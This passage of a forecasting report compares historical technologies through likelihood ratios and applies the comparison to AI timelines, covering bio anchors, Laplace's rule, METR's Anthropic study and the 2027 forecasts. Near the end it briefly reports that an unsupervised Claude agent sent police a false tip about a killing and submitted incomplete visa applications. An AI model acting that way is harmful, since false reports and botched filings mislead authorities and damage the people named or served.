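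A poor first version is no better as a signal. In *Not even wrong*, Evans compares the Wrights' aeroplane with the Bell Rocket Belt, a jet pack that could fly for only 21 seconds. People could dismiss both as toys, but nothing stopped the aeroplane from improving quickly. The Rocket Belt, however, burned almost a litre of fuel a second and would have needed nearly two tonnes for a half-hour flight, as engineers knew in 1962. Evans recommends asking what would have to change for a technology to work, and whether anyone can see how to change it.

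This is good advice but hard to follow. In the same essay, Evans wondered whether the last 10 per cent of the driverless car problem needed a new invention, as he thought Hiram Maxim's flying machine had needed a better engine. Waymo's growth since then suggests that it did not. The comparison was also weak, because Maxim's engines were powerful enough to lift his machine.

### The eight cases compared

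To compare the cases fairly, a forecaster has to pick a date in each one, note the signals visible then, and check whether the capability arrived within, say, fifteen years. Four of the eight capabilities in the table below did, counting the Moon and Mars separately. The table omits the milestones of AI research because they combine many abilities, some of which came early and some late.

| Case and date | Complete design | Experts agreed | Key variable near threshold | Short list of open sub-problems | Commitment | Useful intermediate products | Arrived |
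|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1901 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | 1903 |
| Nuclear chain reaction, end of 1941 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1942 |
| Moon landing, 1962 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | 1969 |
| Driverless taxis, 2016 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2020 |
| Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2, 1849 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | 1991 |
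| Mars expedition, 1969 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Not yet |
| Fusion power plant, 1976 | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Not yet |
| Molecular manufacturing, 1992 | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Not yet |

Some of these entries are debatable. Nobody seems to have measured the precision of Babbage's parts at the time, but Clement's section of the first engine had been running since 1832, so a forecaster could see that the parts were precise enough. The driverless cars of 2016 get a "yes" for their key variable because Google's estimated crash rate was still well above that of human drivers but seemed to be falling fast. Fusion gets a "no" because the triple product was rising quickly but was still about 2,000 times too low in 1976. Moon and Mars each get "partly" for useful products because other customers paid for smaller rockets but not for the giant ones.

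Commitment is hard to identify in the case of flight because the Wrights' modest resources turned out to be enough for the remaining work, which nobody could have known in 1901.

### Likelihood ratios

A signal is useful if it appears more often before arrivals than before stalls. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more often:

likelihood ratio = share of arrivals with the signal ÷ share of stalls with the signal

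Multiplying the odds of arrival by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the signal. If a forecaster starts at even odds and sees a signal with a ratio of 4, the odds become four to one, a probability of 80 per cent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

For commitment, counting "partly" as half, the table gives 3½ out of four arrivals and half out of four stalls, which is a ratio of 7. With so few cases, a single zero could make a ratio infinite. A standard precaution is to add half a case with the signal and half a case without it to each group:

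(3.5 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.8 for arrivals, (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.2 for stalls, and 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4

The same calculation gives the following ratios for every signal. The absence of a signal is also evidence, so it has its own ratio. The last column shows how much the first ratio changes when any one case is left out.

| Signal | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent | Range with one case left out |
|---|---|---|---|
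| Commitment | 4.0 | 0.25 | 3.2 to 6.4 |
| Key variable near its threshold | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 to 5.6 |
| Useful intermediate products | 2.0 | 0.75 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
| Short list of open sub-problems | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| Expert agreement | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Complete design | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.7 to 1.0 |

A complete design has a ratio close to 1 because people draw up designs for things they want, whether or not anyone is about to build them. One determined person can produce one, as Babbage and Drexler did. Most of the arrivals had only partial designs at the date in the table, because the builders worked out the rest as they went. The ratio is slightly below 1, but this doesn't mean that a good design delays anything, since some of the stalls are included partly because their designs became famous without being built.

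Once a forecaster knows that somebody has committed to building a design, as the Science Museum did with Babbage's engine, the design can help them estimate how long the work will take. A table that treats each signal separately cannot show this.

An expert's confidence is even less informative. All eight cases had at least one well-informed person who expected success and worked for it, including Babbage, Langley, von Braun and Drexler, so this signal has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 (4/4 divided by 4/4) and doesn't help predict arrival. Confident doubt is also weak evidence. Newcomb was wrong about flight, while Smalley's side of the argument about assemblers has looked better for most of the time since. Agreement among many experts is slightly more informative than one person's confidence, but the agreement about Mars and fusion came largely from panels of people who hoped to do the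 work.

Commitment has the highest ratio, but it partly reflects a good key variable or a short list of problems, because governments and companies spend money on things that already look likely to work. Multiplying the ratios together would therefore count the same evidence more than once. Commitment can also be hard to see. The American government kept its uranium project and the values of *k* secret, so an outsider at the end of 1941 could not have seen either of the two strongest signals in that case.

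The larger studies cannot confirm or refute the score for commitment. Mullins recorded six attributes of each forecast, including its method, subject and length, but not funding. The Atlantic cable and the *Great Eastern* fit the idea that a feasible technology isn't built until somebody pays for it, but they are also anecdotes. Albright's finding about computers supports two other signals, a measured trend and useful intermediate products, because buyers of each generation of computers helped pay for the next.

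### How fragile the ranking is

Leaving out one case at a time changes the ranking of the signals only slightly. Commitment comes first in seven of the eight trials, though it ties with useful products when Mars is left out. It loses first place only when Babbage's engine is left out, which raises the ratio for key variables to 5.6 and lowers the ratio for commitment to 3.2. The engine is the only stall in which the key variable had already passed its threshold. A complete design comes last in seven of the trials.

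Changing the dates weakens the result more. In March 1939 the chain reaction had almost none of the signals. Nobody had measured *k*, Fermi was doubtful, and there was hardly any money, yet the reactor ran less than four years later. By 2006 fusion had a large international commitment and a triple product about a ninth of what ITER needs, but twenty years later there is still no fusion power plant. If the table used those two dates, the ratio for commitment would fall to 2 and the ratio for key variables to 1.

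The ratios also depend on how driverless cars are classified. This report counts them as an arrival because Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in 2020, but that service was small and limited to one area, and the business still loses money. If they were counted as a stall, a short list of open sub-problems would have the highest ratio, at 2.6, followed by commitment at 2.3. The ratio for useful intermediate products, which depends almost entirely on this one case, would drop to 0.75.

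Chance alone could also produce results like these. Four of the eight cases have a "yes" for the key variable, and three of those are arrivals. Of the 70 ways to assign four yeses among eight cases, 17 put at least three among the four arrivals, so a signal with no predictive value would look at least this good about one time in four. The evidence for key variables is stronger than that because the larger studies also support measured trends, whereas commitment has no such support from large samples.

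Hindsight is harder to correct for. Anyone who fills in the table knows how each case turned out, and may be tempted to call a list of problems short because the builders finished it. Wilbur Wright's list in 1901 was short partly because it left out the wings and the propellers. Muehlhauser thinks the best way to study long-range forecasts would be to start experiments now, with many questions and several methods, but each would take at least ten years to produce a result.

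## What the past cases imply for AI timelines

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, usually that of human experts at most mental work. Nobody can determine the date by measurement, so people argue from earlier technologies. They have used the same example, the aeroplane, to argue that human-level AI is close, that it is very far off, and that nobody can tell when it will arrive.

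### Arguments from one comparison

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that nobody can tell when AI will arrive. Wilbur Wright said flight was fifty years away and flew two years later. Fermi gave the chain reaction a ten per cent chance and ran one less than four years later. Yudkowsky thinks that experts who say "decades away" usually mean they don't see how to do it, which feels the same two years before the event as fifty years before. The date also depends on the few people who know most, so other experts find out late. Yudkowsky concluded that AI would have no fire alarm, meaning no signal that makes it respectable for everybody to react at once.

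He also described a conference panel of leading AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One said a robot could not put away the dishes without breaking any. The other said a program could not score 80 to 90 per cent on a language test where the best programs then scored 50 to 60. A few months later, a program scored about 70.

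Wright's and Fermi's mistaken predictions are a good reason to discount confident pessimism, but they are not evidence that AI is near. Their predictions are famous because the technology arrived, and fusion physicists were too optimistic for decades. Some mistaken pessimism is also unavoidable. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 expects twenty more rolls before every roll, including the last. The argument that people can't predict arrival fails once somebody has a good measurement. By November 1942, for example, Fermi could name the layer of graphite at which his reactor would start. Yudkowsky allows for this, because he thinks people can sometimes forecast a year or two ahead.

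He expected experts to admit to timelines of ten or fifteen years for human-level AI only when it was close. Some forecasters now expect it in 2027. If they are right, his account will have held up well, but if it takes another twenty years, people will have become alarmed much earlier than he expected.

Kokotajlo uses flight to argue for short timelines. In his comparison, the size of a neural network and the length of its training correspond to engine power. The threshold is a network as big as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. Once computers can do that, he expects working out the remaining details to take a few years, as it did after engines matched bird muscle. In 2021 the largest network was about a thousandth of the size of a brain.

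Kokotajlo also attacks a common argument for long timelines, which is that the brain has some important property that AI lacks and that evolution took a long time to produce. Birds can flap, soar and take off from rough ground, but aeroplanes flew without doing any of this. So an objector has to show both that AI needs the property and that nobody will find it soon after computers are powerful enough. His example of such a property is learning from little data. The argument is that if an AI needs far more experience than a person does, it could not learn to run a company by trial and error, because the world would change before it had learned. He thought this was a good argument but was not yet convinced by it.

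Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and wanted a study of other technologies that have a model in nature. Molecular manufacturing is one, and it counts against his argument. Cells prove that molecular machines work, but Drexler's designs still stalled for more than thirty years.

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020), Brooks draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He agrees that large neural networks did for AI what the engine did for flight, and expects them to change the world as aeroplanes did. But he compares reaching human-level AI to reaching the Moon, which no aeroplane will do however much engineers improve it over the next hundred years. He thinks somebody must first invent the equivalent of the rocket, and nobody knows how much gravity it will have to overcome. Brooks admits that he held this belief before he found the analogy.

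Tsiolkovsky published his rocket formula in 1903, the year the Wrights first flew, and engineers developed rockets alongside aeroplanes. Astronauts reached the Moon 66 years after that first flight, and eight years after Kennedy committed the money. So even if AI does need a second invention, the rocket analogy gives no reason to expect a wait of centuries. Brooks's view does predict that current methods will stop producing progress. In the six years since, that hasn't happened in mathematics and programming, though AI is still poor at physical work.

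*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s*, by a writer who studied nanotechnology in India, compares AI to the nanotechnology boom. The writer recalls that President Clinton promised computers the size of a teardrop, and that an American government agency projected a market of over $1 trillion by 2015. People stopped using the word, but the research ended up in display screens, vaccines and chips. The writer does not predict that AI will fail, but thinks the hype around it would be harder to abandon quietly, because chatbots are both the demonstration and the product, and private investors have put in at least ten times the $45 billion or so that the US government has spent on nanotechnology since 2001.

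The comparison with nanotechnology is a weak guide to when AI capabilities will arrive because, unlike AI, Drexler's proposed factories had no customers and, for decades, no measured progress. It is more useful as a warning about wording, since a forecast about "nanotechnology" could be right about vaccines and wrong about factories.

### Forecasts from computing power

Several forecasters treated computing power as the key variable and the human brain as the threshold. If the variable grows by a steady factor each year, the wait is

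years = log(threshold ÷ present level) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2030. In his book he predicted "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028, though critics often give 2010 as his date for human-level AI.

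Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, used the retina to make a new estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain. Programs that detect edges and motion about as well as the retina need roughly a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated 100 trillion, ten times his earlier figure. He expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s, and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots with such computers to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. He was about right on the hardware. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2025 for $1,999 does roughly 100 trillion calculations a second, but nobody would say that a home computer containing one is as intelligent as a person.

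In 2005, Ray Kurzweil set a higher threshold of 10,000 trillion calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that by about 2020. Today $1,000 still buys less than a hundredth of that at ordinary precision. His date for human-level AI, 2029, may still prove more accurate than the price forecast behind it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, published a forecast around 2010 that centred on 2028, also partly because computing power was growing steadily.

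Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, the most careful work of this kind, estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a human-level system with the methods of 2020, rather than the speed of a brain. Cotra averaged several guesses from biology, such as the computation a brain does in a lifetime, weighting each by how plausible it seemed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

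Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, checks Cotra's inputs against later data. Cotra came close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computation would get cheaper, but underestimated *algorithmic progress*, the yearly growth in how efficiently programs use computation. Cotra expected about 30 per cent a year, and the actual figure was about 200 per cent. The estimate came mainly from a study of six programs for image recognition, a field where researchers had already made the easy gains, and Cotra then lowered it further. Cotra's report says this part received the least time.

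Combining hardware and algorithms, Cotra's assumptions implied a 3.6-fold improvement each year, and the real figure was 10.7-fold. The gap to cross was about twelve factors of ten:

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, and 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Counted from 2020, these give about 2042 and 2032. Cotra's own date was later because she assumed spending would eventually slow down. John Crox made a similar correction to Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model and got 2030.

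| Forecast | Human-level AI | The computing forecast by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 2028 | Cheap hardware came years early |
| Moravec, late 1990s | By 2050 | About right |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029 | Over 100 times too optimistic on price |
| Legg, about 2010 | 2028 | Not stated precisely enough to score |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2052 | Growth about three times faster each year than assumed |
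| Davidson, 2023 | 2043 | The same |

None of these dates has passed, so nobody can show yet that they are wrong. The dates near 2028 look better than those of the 1960s, but people have more reason to remember an old forecast while it still looks plausible.

Yudkowsky replied to Cotra in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that such methods never work, because nobody knows the threshold. A brain runs on 20 watts, but no one expects human-level AI as soon as a computer runs on 20 watts, and he thinks matching the brain's calculations is no better a guide. Estimates of the threshold do differ widely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, at least a million times Moravec's figure. Fermi's threshold was exactly 1 by definition, Lawson calculated the one for fusion, and Wright used a glider to measure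 the one for flight, but the threshold for AI rests on an analogy with the brain.

How much an error in the compute threshold shifts the forecast date depends on the growth rate. If the true threshold is a million times higher than a forecaster assumes, the date moves back about six years at the recent pace of 10.7-fold growth a year, and eleven years at the pace Cotra assumed. Astral Codex Ten therefore treats the growth rate as the bigger error, and notes that keeping only the most likely biological guess hardly changes the result. It also points out that Yudkowsky expected AI to need a new paradigm, which has not appeared, though his expectation of earlier dates looks right. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to that review, argues that estimating the computation needed was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can settle this until human-level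 AI exists, because both sides are guessing at the threshold.

### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders instead listed ten things that must all happen by 2043, estimated the chance of each given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
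| Robots become cheap and capable | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

They set a very high bar. AI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less and on a large scale. A superhuman AI that cost too much to run would not count. The judges of the essay contest they entered put the chance between 10 and 45 per cent.

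Multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a low total even when each step is likely. Ten steps at 79 per cent each give about 10 per cent. Using Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates, a reader who is now certain of the first three steps still gets about 10 per cent from the other seven, partly because they put the chance of avoiding all five "derailments" at 38 per cent. They acknowledge that long lists have this effect, and say a fair critic should ask whether they ignored other routes or forgot to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps. They think they did neither, because their steps are generic and they raised their estimates for chips and power to reflect that a world close to human-level AI would build more of both.

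Gwern Branwen's essay *Technology Forecasting* makes a general objection to forecasting from a detailed design, which is that a technology fails only if every way of building it fails. The atomic bomb project, for example, tried three methods of making bomb material. Suppose each had an independent 50 per cent chance of working. A forecaster who thought the bomb needed all three would have put its chance at 12.5 per cent, but it needed only one, which gives 87.5 per cent.

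Gwern accepts multiplying the probabilities of separate steps where physics forbids a goal or where every route passes through one bottleneck. The objection is therefore stronger against some of the ten steps than others. Engineers can trade computing power against better algorithms, and may not need to solve fast learning separately. But they cannot work around a war that stops chip production, and the definition requires robots.

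The problems that still had to be solved for a Moon landing in 1961 can be listed as eight. An engineer who gave each one an 80 per cent chance and multiplied the chances together would have got 17 per cent for the landing. One who grouped the problems into four and gave each group 80 per cent would have got 41 per cent. The landing's success doesn't prove 17 per cent wrong, but a forecast should not depend so much on how finely somebody divides the list. People also tend to forget that engineers who solve one problem often learn how to solve the next.

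### Counting the years of failure

A much simpler method ignores the technology. Suppose a thing has some fixed but unknown chance of happening each year, and every value of that chance is equally likely beforehand. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that after *n* years of failure the chance of success in the next year is

1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

and it follows that the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1).

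In 1901, 102 years after Cayley's disc, the rule gives a chance of flight of 1 ÷ 104, or about 1 per cent, for the coming year and 2 per cent within two years. The Wrights flew in 1903. For AI, counting from 1956, when the field got its name, the rule gives a chance of 1 ÷ 72, or 1.4 per cent, for the coming year and 12 per cent within ten years. The chance does not reach one half until 2097.

The rule does better on fusion. In 1995, the trend in the triple product pointed to a reactor-grade plasma in five or six years. The rule, based on forty years of failure, gave a power plant a 13 per cent chance within six years, which was a sensible warning. But at the time of Bhabha's speech in 1955, with no failures yet, it would have given a 95 per cent chance by 1975, which is no better than Bhabha's forecast. The rule works only when there is a long record and the future resembles it.

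The estimate also depends mostly on the starting date. Counting from the Wrights' first glider in 1900 gives flight a one-in-three chance of arriving in the next year. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, gives human-level AI a 6 per cent chance next year and 40 per cent within ten years. A participant in the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that Open Philanthropy's report on base rates gave much later dates than Cotra's, although the same organisation published both.

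The rule works best as a starting point, to be updated with other evidence. Starting from 1956, it gives human-level AI a 17 per cent chance within fifteen years, or odds of about one to five. In the comparison of eight cases, commitment had a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the chance to about 46 per cent. Choosing other dates gave a ratio of 2, which raises it to about 30 per cent. Eight cases are too few to narrow that range.

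### The signals in late 2026

Computing power is growing fast, but nobody knows how much a given capability needs, so forecasters have looked for variables closer to the capability. The AI Futures Project, led by Kokotajlo, at first used METR's time horizon to predict when an AI could replace a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say this had "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear what horizon such an AI would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer *uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. They take the amount by which uplift exceeds 1, measure how quickly it doubles, and extend the trend. Uplift has a more natural threshold, but most of the data are engineers' estimates of their own speed.

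Naming the open sub-problems is easier than knowing how many there are. The main one is judgement in work where nobody can check success quickly. Newsroom America notes, for example, that companies find it harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because it takes a long time to see whether the choice was good. In one of METR's new tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

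Reliability is another unsolved problem. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on some programming tasks that take people years or decades, provided that the results are easy to check. For a 90 per cent success rate, it predicted tasks of only hours or days. People can list the remaining problems, as NASA's engineers could in 1961. But NASA's engineers knew which flight would settle each one, and no one has designed a test that would show that an AI's judgement is good enough.

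Commitment is the clearest signal, since investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. But unlike the Apollo program's funders, they expect a profit.

AI also has useful intermediate products, which most of the stalled technologies lacked. Customers are paying for these products for now, but their usefulness is less certain than sales suggest. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a study, which Ars Technica reported in October, in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people could not review the code fast enough.

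### The forecasts of November 2026

On 5 November METR published a study that changed many forecasts. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

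Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Taking 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same answer, 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7.) Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model.

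All of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI and keep the best human team in the world. They also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. They used several methods:

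| What they extended | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| "Research taste", AI's skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing gain in software speed per benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | During 2027 |
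| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The six forecasts give similar dates, but their methods share much of their evidence, so they are closer to one forecast than to six. If AI's contribution is smaller than METR guessed, most of the dates will move together. The group's dates have also changed a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their 2025 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace it described, a figure later revised to 75 per cent. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts hardly changed in August, but one report brought them forward sharply in November. Cotra made a similar large revision in March after one new result, but the earlier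 trend predicted better.

METR's evidence is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings. On a benchmark index that anyone can understand, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before, but including every developer's models lowers that to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year ago, without the qualification about well-specified tasks in its summary. The argument for longer timelines starts from that qualification.

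### The case for longer timelines

The best current argument accepts the measurements but points out that they mostly cover work with checkable answers. Research also requires people to decide which questions matter and whether a surprising result means anything, and if AI can't do that, people remain the bottleneck. Suppose AI does half of the work in a research project ten times as fast and doesn't help with the other half. The whole project then runs

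1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8 times as fast

and would never run more than twice as fast, however quick the AI became. If people are needed for only a fifth of the work, the ceiling is five. A speed-up of about 1.7 is therefore compatible with an explosion next year and with a plateau just above the present level. Toner, Beers and colleagues, in *When AI Builds AI*, report the same split among observers. Some see full automation of AI research on the way, and others see an ordinary extension of software tools.

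Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns, but adds that the estimates could be wrong and that bottlenecks could still appear. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) AI research is easier to check than philosophy because researchers can measure whether a new training method raises a model's scores, though a large experiment can take months. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said that much more work is needed to understand them.

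Of the past cases, driverless cars most support longer AI timelines. Google's cars drove well in 2015, but Waymo needed another decade to handle the rare cases at scale. However, a car has to be safe on every trip, while a company can run a research agent a hundred times and keep the one result that works.

### What could still cause a stall

Lack of money is the obvious risk to AI progress, because it stopped Babbage and the Mars expedition and slowed fusion. In October, reports put OpenAI's annual revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion below earlier figures, which Axios explained had counted sales through partners in full. That is still a large business, but investors have priced in much more. If spending stopped growing and computing power stayed level, better algorithms alone would give a threefold improvement each year instead of 10.7-fold, and a trillionfold improvement would take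 25 years instead of 12. Progress might slow even more, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. But the industry has already made part of the trillionfold improvement since 2020.

Rare failures could stop a company quickly, as they did Cruise. Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website. In response, it cut its internal tests off from the live internet. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but an agent that works unsupervised for days has many more chances to do something harmful than a chatbot.

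Regulation could also stop AI, as the 1963 test-ban treaty helped to stop Project Orion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 30 per cent chance that regulation would derail AI before 2043, and expected governments to act more forcefully as AI improved.

Lifland and colleagues, who forecast 2027, want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe. The first signs of such a deliberate slowdown would probably appear in cancelled orders and budgets, as they did when the Mars plans ended. If the slowdown happens, nobody will be able to score the forecasts that assumed it wouldn't, just as nobody can score the faster dates in the 1976 fusion plan.
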